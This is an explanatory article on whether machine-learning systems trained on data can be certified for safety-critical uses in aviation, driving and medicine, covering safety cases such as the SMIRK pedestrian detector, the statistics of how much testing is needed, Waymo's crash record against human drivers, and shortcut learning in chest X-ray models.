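# Can models trained only on data be certified for high-stakes safety uses?

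## What certification asks and what "trained only on data" means

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from recorded examples instead of instructions that engineers write. A program that grades photographs of the retina learns from photographs of earlier patients, and a program that steers a car may learn from recordings of people driving. Medicine and road transport have long-standing rules about what a maker must show before a product reaches patients or traffic. Those rules were developed for devices and software whose designers could explain each part, so they are a poor fit for systems that learn from examples. For about a decade, engineers, regulators and researchers have been working out what makers of these systems should have to show instead.

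Certification is a decision by a regulator or authorised body that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. In the general vocabulary of standards, the essential point is that a third party decides. *Certification*, an entry in a lexicon from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term as a procedure in which that party gives written assurance that a product, process or person conforms to specific requirements. However, the IEC, the international body for electrical standards, notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

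Certification depends as much on the stated use as on the system. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe three hypothetical uses of the same neural network design, which reads airport runway signs. If the network only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them, a low level of assurance is enough. If it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, it needs a higher level. In an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs one of the two highest levels.

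In conversation, people sometimes use "certification" for weaker forms of assurance. A benchmark score counts right answers on a fixed test set, usually without weighing how much harm each wrong answer would do. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40 mph speed sign. Reading it as 30 or as 70 counts as one error in either case, but reading it as 70 is far more dangerous. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that small changes to an input, such as slightly altered pixels, leave the output unchanged, which is little evidence of how well the system works in rain. A manufacturer's own declaration comes from the party that wants to sell the product. The *first-party attestation* entry in Electropedia, an international technical vocabulary, classifies such declarations separately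 and advises against the word "self-certification", because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. Some vehicle markets nevertheless rely on manufacturers' declarations.

### How engineers certify ordinary software

The work starts with hazards, such as an overdose from an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. Engineers derive a requirement from this hazard, for instance that the pump shall stop when the delivered dose reaches the limit a nurse has set. A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare the dose with the limit and stop the motor. A tester runs the pump to just below the limit and then to the limit. An assessor can trace this chain from the overdose down to the code that prevents it, or from any line of code back up to the reason it exists.

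Aviation applies the idea very strictly. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey by engineers from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, describes the rule for airborne software. Tracing between requirements and code must run both ways, so that every line on board has a requirement that justifies it, because a line without one may do something nobody intended. Tests must cover both the requirements and the code. For the most critical functions, DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The worse a failure would be, the more of this work a developer has to do.

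### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A neural network is harder to trace to its requirements than those few lines. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian detector with about 7.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Its code multiplies, adds and passes the result to the next layer. That code traces to a requirement well enough, but much the same code would run a network that recognises cats. The parameters make this network find pedestrians, and nobody can point to the ones that implement the requirement "detect children". Code coverage stops being informative for the same reason. Processing a single image runs nearly every line, so full coverage takes almost no effort.

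The requirement itself is hard to write. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that has to find a runway. No one can describe every way a runway may look in every kind of weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and count on them to complete the specification. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 229 papers, describe this as a shift from deduction to induction. Programmers used to deduce a system's behaviour from rules they had written, whereas now a training procedure induces the rules from data, so the specification moves out of the code and into the data and the learning process. Many developers like this because they could not have written the specification anyway. But Hawkins and colleagues point out that safety incidents are rare, and the developer must still show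 control over them, against concrete requirements that the data alone do not supply.

The obstacle may be the standards rather than the law. European aviation rules require, roughly, that a system perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions, and Vidot and colleagues expected no change to that text for networks that stop learning before they enter service. They thought the standards lacked an accepted way of showing that a network complies. Dmitriev and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with the existing aviation standard. They turned "recognise a sign less than 75 metres away" into "recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high", and reviewed the training images as if they were requirements. They concluded that the version that only reads signs aloud could meet the standard. The result is modest because the standard requires mostly testing and some review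 at that version's level, and they left gaps open at the higher levels.

The EU's aviation safety agency uses the term "learning assurance" for a development process that adds data management, training and checks on the trained model to the traditional steps. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) draws the process as a W instead of the V that engineers usually use. Near the end of the process, an independent review checks whether the team used suitable data correctly.

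For road vehicles, four standards come up again and again:

- ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic parts malfunction.
- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, for example because a camera system fails to make out a pedestrian.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, sets out a safety lifecycle for AI in road vehicles, from the quality of training data to monitoring in use.
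- UL 4600, an American standard, covers what a maker should argue and document to show that an autonomous product, such as a driverless car, is safe.

In 2021, Tambon and colleagues found no published standard specifically for certifying machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 has since partly filled that gap, but it has not settled how to certify end-to-end driving models, in which one trained network maps sensor input to a path or to steering and braking. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, still thought it difficult to justify such a system by standards alone, because validated standards for it were lacking. Developers of these models therefore have to make their own argument that the system is safe.

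### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians within 80 metres". Evidence is a test result, log or other record that an assessor can inspect. The argument is the reasoning connecting the evidence to the claim, and an assessor can reject it even when all the evidence is sound.

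Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers have long used safety cases, which predate machine learning. Lee and colleagues stress that classical safety cases relied on fixed specifications, known ways of failing and predictable parts. Large general-purpose AI models don't meet these conditions, since developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and its supplier may change it without notice. A safety case is easier to make for a detector with frozen parameters and one narrow task. Such a detector also lacks a full specification, but it stays the same over time.

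Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages, in which the developer sets the scope, derives safety requirements for the component, and then justifies in turn the data, the training, the testing and the integration into the whole system. Each stage ends with a written argument and the records that support it. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use.

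SMIRK, built by Borg and colleagues, is an unusually complete public example. It is an emergency braking system for cars, and it exists only in a simulator. Radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a separate anomaly detector rejects images that do not resemble the training data. The operating conditions are very easy: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line.

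A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, who could die, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake needlessly, which can kill someone and which the driver has no chance to counteract. To address both hazards, the system requirement is that SMIRK brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team then set numerical requirements for the learned component, which included identifying pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93% and raising no more than one false detection per thousand images.

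The top claim of the safety case is that the pedestrian-recognition component satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it, within those operating conditions. In simplified form, the claims underneath and their evidence look like this:

| Claim | Evidence from Borg and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The requirements are the right ones | The hazard workshop; a formal inspection of the requirements by reviewers from the partner organisations |
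| The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Scripts for 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones; automatic checks of distances, positions and proportions |
| The training was sound | A log of design choices; results on 139,526 internal test images |
| The trained model meets the requirements on new data | Results on 208,884 further images, which engineers from another company tested and whose human figures never appear in the training data |
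| The component works inside the whole system | 38 simulated driving scenarios, run again with random variation; a log of known errors |

On the independent test images, the component correctly detected a pedestrian in 94.4% of cases, above the 93% target. The network alone made too many false detections, about 2 per thousand images within 80 metres, but the anomaly detector cut them to 0.15 per thousand.

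An assessor would want to look beyond the average, which still passed. The anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. More than nine in ten of the additional misses were of a single figure, a male construction worker, and the training data contained nobody in such clothes. The paperwork is also inconsistent. Under one written requirement, the component may miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive frames, but the table of results applies a limit of 3%. The measured share was 2.3%, so the component meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement.

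The car using SMIRK hit the pedestrian in 2 of the 25 driving scenarios that contained one. Both times SMIRK braked at the first possible moment, but the person was too close. In one scenario, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. SMIRK met its requirement in both collisions, which is consistent with a top claim about a component but would not be enough for a claim about the safety of a car.

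Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths. AMLAS provides no method for doing so, since it takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from domain experts or regulators. A safety case can therefore be complete even if nobody has justified its target.

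SMIRK is far from ready for approval. Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle, and they expect the data and deployment work to change most for a system that drives on real roads. Nothing appears in their simulator unless a script puts it there, so it contained hardly any of the bins, posters and shadows that might fool the detector outdoors. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the safety case needed 34 separate documents and data sets.

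Chen and colleagues note that AMLAS relies on manual work, that its evidence is costly to produce, and that it does not fully deal with systems that keep learning in use. They also report that engineers sometimes write safety arguments to document decisions they have already made. One remedy they favour is to write counterarguments into the case, so that the developer must either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The construction worker example would be a good counterargument to include.

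The approach can also be applied to newer kinds of system, though the hazards change. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while someone is standing behind it. Their safety case therefore needs to claim that the model refuses dangerous instructions and carries out safe ones, which a safety case for a pedestrian detector does not.

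### What "trained only on data" covers

The phrase suggests a clean category, but in practice there is a scale, which runs roughly from the least expert guidance to the most:

- Self-supervised learning: the model predicts a hidden or later part of a recording from the rest, for example the next frames of a driving video. Nobody labels anything.
- Mined labels: software extracts the answers from records that people made for another purpose, such as a radiologist's written report.
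- Expert labels: specialists look at each example and record what they take to be the right answer.
- Ordinary recorded behaviour: the model copies what people did in the normal course of things, such as how drivers steered. This is a form of imitation learning.
- Curated demonstrations: experts perform the task for the model to copy, or choose which recordings it should copy.
- Expert feedback: experts score, rank or correct the model's outputs, and developers use the verdicts to train it further.
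- Rules: experts write down constraints, which developers build into the training or into separate code that runs beside the model.

A data-only model learns only from ordinary recorded behaviour, with no expert choosing its demonstrations, scoring its outputs or writing rules for it. Training counts as human-guided once someone curates the demonstrations. The order from data-only to human-guided is rough, because a specialist's label can hold far more expertise than a commuter's steering. The border is also partly a convention, because a developer who deletes recordings of a driver running a red light has already begun to curate.

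A medical example that relies on expert labels is a model for retinal images from a study by Krause and others, cited by Hawkins and colleagues. Three retinal specialists judged the images, first by majority vote and then by discussing their disagreements until they settled on an answer. With the settled labels, the same model showed 30% fewer errors in relative terms. No one had written rules for the model or scored its outputs, but the figure an assessor would read still depended on the specialists' judgement and how they resolved their disagreements.

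SMIRK is harder to place because its detector is data-only by the definition above, but the system around it is not. The simulator supplies each pedestrian's position, so no person labelled the images, and in that respect the detector is close to the data-only end. But engineers scripted every scenario. They modelled the mix of pedestrians on fatal accidents in Sweden, then raised the share of women for fairness. They also added a small rule-based check to the finished system, which encodes facts such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

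Choosing data involves judgement even when nobody labels or scripts anything. Hawkins and colleagues mention a kidney-failure model from the AI company DeepMind, for which 93.6% of the training records came from male patients. They also mention models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die, which are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, and those rules depend on how many beds are free. Such a model learns partly about the disease and partly about the decisions of the people who ran the ward. Few systems in real use are therefore likely to be at the pure end of the scale, and an assessor who hears "trained only on data" should ask who chose the data and who decided what counted as the right answer.

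Can a regulator certify a data-only model for uses where its errors can kill people? Does human guidance make certification easier, or does it only seem to?

The answer to the second question may differ along the scale. SMIRK's rule about flying pedestrians runs as separate code, so an assessor can trace it to a requirement and test it like the lines of code in the infusion pump. Demonstrations and feedback pass through training and end up in the parameters with everything else, where the assessor can't point to them, just as they can't point to the requirement about children. Demonstrations and feedback may still make the model safer, but the evidence has to show that.

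## Setting a safety target and working out how much testing it needs

A regulator would ask why SMIRK's 93% target is enough, and the developer can't justify it by examining the model. The developer has to base the target on a tolerable number of accidents, how well people do the same job, or the performance of a product already on the market. That choice also determines how much testing the developer has to do, which for rare harms may be more than anyone can carry out.

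### Choosing the target

Aviation uses absolute failure rates. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces the scale aircraft designers use, in which failures with worse consequences must be rarer, down to one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure. The paper's illustrative target for a neural network that looks for the runway is much less strict, at one failure in 10,000 approaches, because conventional systems on board check and limit what the network can do. An absolute rate is fixed, and engineers can divide it among the parts of a system. But someone has to justify the number, and testing cannot confirm the strictest rates.

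For driverless cars, the usual safety standard is a human driver. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, uses the term "positive risk balance" in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) for the idea that a computer should drive at least as safely as a person. Society already tolerates the risk of human driving, so a machine that matches it doesn't increase the overall risk. People disagree about how much safer than a human the machine should be. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that a low standard might let the technology improve sooner and save more lives in total, but crashes while the technology is immature might cause a backlash that ends the industry.

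The target also depends on which human driver is the benchmark. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, so "no worse than a competent human" is a much stricter target than "no worse than the average". The average also changes over time. The US road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better.

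A developer can also aim for a new product to be no worse than an approved one, a familiar approach in medicine. Both products can read the same patients' scans, so neither gets the easier cases, and the older one has a record in use. The usual test is for non-inferiority, which means that the new product is not worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. But the new product inherits the old one's weaknesses, and the margins can add up. If each product's miss rate may be one percentage point higher than its predecessor's, five approvals that all follow the rule can raise the miss rate by five points.

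Any of these targets can hide harm if it is an average. Suppose human drivers in some city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over a certain distance, and an automated fleet kills 40 of each over the same distance. Total deaths fall by 20%, but twice as many pedestrians die. SMIRK's passing average hid the problem with the construction worker in the same way. The ITF therefore wants regulators to supplement simple comparisons with like-for-like ones and to look at who bears the risk. That is sensible, but every extra group needs its own evidence, as the arithmetic below shows.

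### How much testing without a failure

Suppose the target is a probability of failure of at most p per mile. A car that only just misses the target gets through one mile without failing with probability 1 − p. If all miles are equally risky and independent of each other, it gets through n miles with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer wants a test that such a car would pass at most 5% of the time, so

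(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula becomes

n = ln(1/0.05) / p ≈ 3/p,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. Turned round, this is the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n. It also means that a clean record is good evidence only if a system at the limit would have failed about three times over the same distance.

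*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the car is safe enough.

Kalra and Paddock, at the American research organisation RAND, applied the formula to road deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, p is 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

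That test only shows that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is better takes much longer if the improvement is small. If the car is 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the test would take about 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43, and a gap of 11 is only just larger than chance alone would explain. The car would still have only a 50% chance of passing, because chance could also push its death count above 43. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or about five centuries for the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

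Kalra and Paddock used the normal distribution for these comparisons, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argues is inaccurate when fatal crashes are few. This matters little in the 20% case, with its 40-odd deaths, but a lot for larger improvements. For a car that is 80% safer, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. An exact calculation gives 578 million miles with up to two deaths allowed, and such a car would have about an 87% chance of passing. So the often-quoted "billions of miles" apply to cars that are slightly safer than people, and showing that a much safer car is safer could take far less driving.

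### The same sum for a medical model

For a model that screens for a disease, the most important failure is a missed case. Only patients who have the disease can be missed, so only they count as trials. If the model detects the disease in all 60 such patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on its miss rate. When 1% of the people screened have the disease, finding those 60 takes about 6,000 patients. A study that size is large but feasible, and the 5,940 patients without the disease also provide a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

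The no-miss test often fails good models. A model that misses 2% of cases would get through 60 diseased patients without a miss only about 30% of the time. To allow one miss and still claim a miss rate below 5%, the developer needs 93 diseased patients, which means testing about 9,300 people.

If one patient in ten belongs to a group in which the disease looks different, the original 6,000 patients include 600 from this group, of whom about 6 are ill. Even if the model misses none of the 6, its miss rate in the group could be as high as 39%. To lower that limit to 5%, the study needs 6,000 members of the group, or 60,000 patients if it recruits from everyone. Hospitals can save effort by taking known cases from their archives, but these may be more advanced than cases in a screening programme, and easier to spot.

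The 60 also have to be 60 different patients, because a model tends to get several images of one person all right or all wrong. The developer must not have used these patients' images before. Durand and colleagues recommend that a separate quality team keep a "certification set" that the developers never see. Testing even a data-only model still requires expert judgement, because somebody has to establish which of the 6,000 patients were really ill.

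### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software long before neural networks were used in cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

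Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked at two ways around the problem. The first was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, removing 23 bugs would be enough to reach the target, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second was redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and their outputs are put to a vote. The calculated failure probability is then much lower, but only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do would take as much testing as before.

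Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that testing, growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice can each support only limited claims, and that combining them supports stronger claims but often still falls several orders of magnitude short of the target. In their view, authorities could then accept a system with limited confidence, refuse it, or openly set an easier target, which would be a political decision about acceptable risk. They thought the aviation software standard of the time avoided this choice by requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it.

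Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The paper was a reply to some engineers' conclusion that nobody should put numbers on software failures. Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit on what a developer can show, which depends on the system, the budget and the evidence.

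Safety targets differ enormously between uses. Butler and Finelli's argument concerns "ultrareliability", meaning less than one failure in 10 million hours. A 5% limit on misses for a screening model is far less strict. The human death rate on American roads, at 25 miles per hour, is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, just above the ultrareliability limit. Testing alone therefore cannot show that a system meets an aircraft-style target, but it can for many medical targets. For road deaths it is possible in principle, though a developer could hardly finish the testing before putting a large fleet on the road, as Kalra and Paddock also concluded.

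### Getting by with less testing

One reply is to count evidence from before the road test. Bayesian inference starts with a probability that the system is safe enough, the "prior", and updates it as results come in. When failures are rare or absent, the result depends heavily on the prior, so a prior chosen for convenience can make the result badly misleading. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cautious variant. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the developers reached their goal", and the method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits it.

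The formula in the 2020 paper shows how much this helps. Suppose the goal is a car a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who is 50% sure needs about 273 million, so the prior barely reduces the testing, and one who is 10% sure needs about 476 million. A death would be very surprising in a car that met the goal, so if one occurs, the assessor who was 90% sure needs about 1.6 billion miles. That figure assumes that the best achievable rate is the one Zhao and colleagues give as an example.

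The most important question is where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods and may know how often similar subsystems turned out to be sound. An end-to-end driving model on its own offers much less of this evidence. Human-written components could therefore make certification easier, partly because an assessor can have good reasons to trust them before testing begins.

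The records have to be good too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to let a car's planned move go ahead. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still become too optimistic. Telling the two apart is hard because, when the car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked.

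Another reply is to count less severe events, which are much more common. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a car's injury rate is no worse than the human one, and 161 million would usually be enough to show a 20% improvement. Drawing conclusions about deaths from injuries requires assuming that the two occur in the same ratio for the machine as for people. A car that avoids every minor collision but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at full speed would break that assumption. Disengagements, where a human takes over from the system, are even weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trend in disengagements may help a company plan its testing but should not be used to support a safety claim.

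Simulation is the third possibility. By 2020 the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles counted like real ones, that would have been enough for most of the test distances calculated above. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, but it is then uncertain whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the software that judges the results is right. A driving simulator would have to include rare dangers about as often as they occur on real roads, and show them to the sensors as they really look.

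Showing that a system is unsafe takes less testing than showing that it is safe. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that estimated that the planning module in Autoware Universe, a driving system, crashes about once every 240 miles. That is roughly 2,000 times the human rate, and no plausible error in the simulator would make it a good result. But the test gave the planner perfect knowledge of the objects around it, so it excluded any mistakes by the cameras and perception network. A very low crash rate in the same test would therefore have been little evidence that the whole car was safe.

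### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo's cars have now driven enough on real roads for some of these comparisons. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The human figures come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

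| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo plots its own intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human benchmark is known exactly. The last row's interval is wide despite the large reduction because it is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

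Most of the several objections to the comparison with human drivers are modest. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate may not fit these cities, and the interval does not include that uncertainty. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which airbags deploy, which if anything favours the human drivers.

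A stronger objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, summarises a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of the gap. Nobody has a matching figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. However, 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, and as a rough check, removing the same share of serious crashes from the benchmark still leaves Waymo with about 91% fewer serious crashes.

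The percentages also depend on the city and the type of crash. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Driving late at night is riskier, but the benchmark can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

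Waymo's researchers designed the comparison, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals and release the data so that others can repeat it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check from outside the company. It uses crash reports from every company that files them to compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show how often any company's cars crash.

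Some of the samples in this record are still too small to show much. In a post from June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had the same clean record about 30% of the time. By the rule of three, human drivers would need to have had about 3 crashes over the same distance before a clean record is good evidence that the cars are safer. In Los Angeles, where the cars also had no such crashes, human drivers would have had about 10, so the clean record there is strong evidence.

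Waymo's record is too short to judge deaths. Waymo counts them among the serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. If one of the three serious crashes was fatal, the distance needed would be nearer 435 million miles. These figures are only a guide, since the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles.

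The injury rate is an unreliable guide to the death rate, because the share of injury crashes that are serious or fatal can differ between human drivers and an automated system. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious or fatal one, whereas Waymo has about 60. This difference favours Waymo, but it is very uncertain because Waymo has had only three serious crashes, and another company's system might not have a similar ratio. There is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes far fewer injuries than human drivers in the same cities. It probably also causes fewer deaths, but the crash record has not shown this yet.

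These results are for a whole service, including remote staff who respond when the cars request help. They don't transfer to another company's end-to-end driving model, even if its task is similar. But the same statistics can be used for any system, because a crash counts the same whether the driving came from raw recordings, expert demonstrations or written rules.

### When the roads or the model change

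The formula n = 3/p assumes that every mile has the same risk, both in testing and afterwards. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. Suppose a car passes its 275-million-mile test without driving in snow, and then 2% of its driving is in snow, where its death rate is 100 times the target. If it exactly meets the target everywhere else, its overall death rate will be about three times the target. A longer test on dry roads would not reveal this. None of Waymo's five areas gets appreciable snow, so neither its record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow.

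The same holds for a screening model. Test results from the 60 diseased patients are evidence about similar patients scanned on similar machines, but not about patients at a hospital that sees earlier stages of the disease. Durand and colleagues therefore want developers to list all the conditions in which the model will operate, with the expected share of each, and to make the test set match, though this can't account for conditions that nobody thought to list.

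A new version of the model causes a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. A small change to ordinary software may affect a few lines, so an engineer can often argue that the rest behaves as before. But retraining a network can change every parameter, including those that previously handled a rare situation correctly.

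Waymo pools data from all its software releases, which is usual in studies of car safety. The pooled record shows how the service has affected road safety so far. To judge whether the next release is safe, Waymo relies on a separate approval process with its own tests and safety case.

The arithmetic shows why it has little choice. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so a version used for a month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have between three and four serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a month without one would be just enough to show that the new version is no worse than they are. A month without a death could only show that the death rate is below about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate.

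An assessor can carry over some evidence from the old version, but only with an argument for doing so. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover a new version or a new environment, using what the assessor already knows about how the old and new failure rates are related. If there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the old version's test miles still provide some evidence of the new version's safety. For a retrained network, the developer has to find that reason by testing the new model, because nobody can tell from its parameters whether it is at least as safe.

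## How data-driven medical models fail

Researchers have repeatedly found that medical models that did well in their developers' tests did much worse elsewhere, or performed the wrong task well. Most of these studies measure performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

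### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Shortcut learning occurs when a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but has no stable connection to that answer. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied it with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on images from Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health, and held back the images from Indiana for testing. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

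Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network that identifies the hospital can predict pneumonia well without using signs of disease in the lungs. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, they got an AUC of 0.861. They also trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two. It could identify the hospital from the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but also from most other parts of the image.

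This shortcut inflated the network's score on the pooled test set, because in nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, the sick one came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank all those pairs correctly. On each hospital's patients alone, the network had an AUC of only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A regulator could have exposed the problem by asking for separate results from each hospital, which requires no new data. With its threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network raised false alarms for 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% of those in Indiana.

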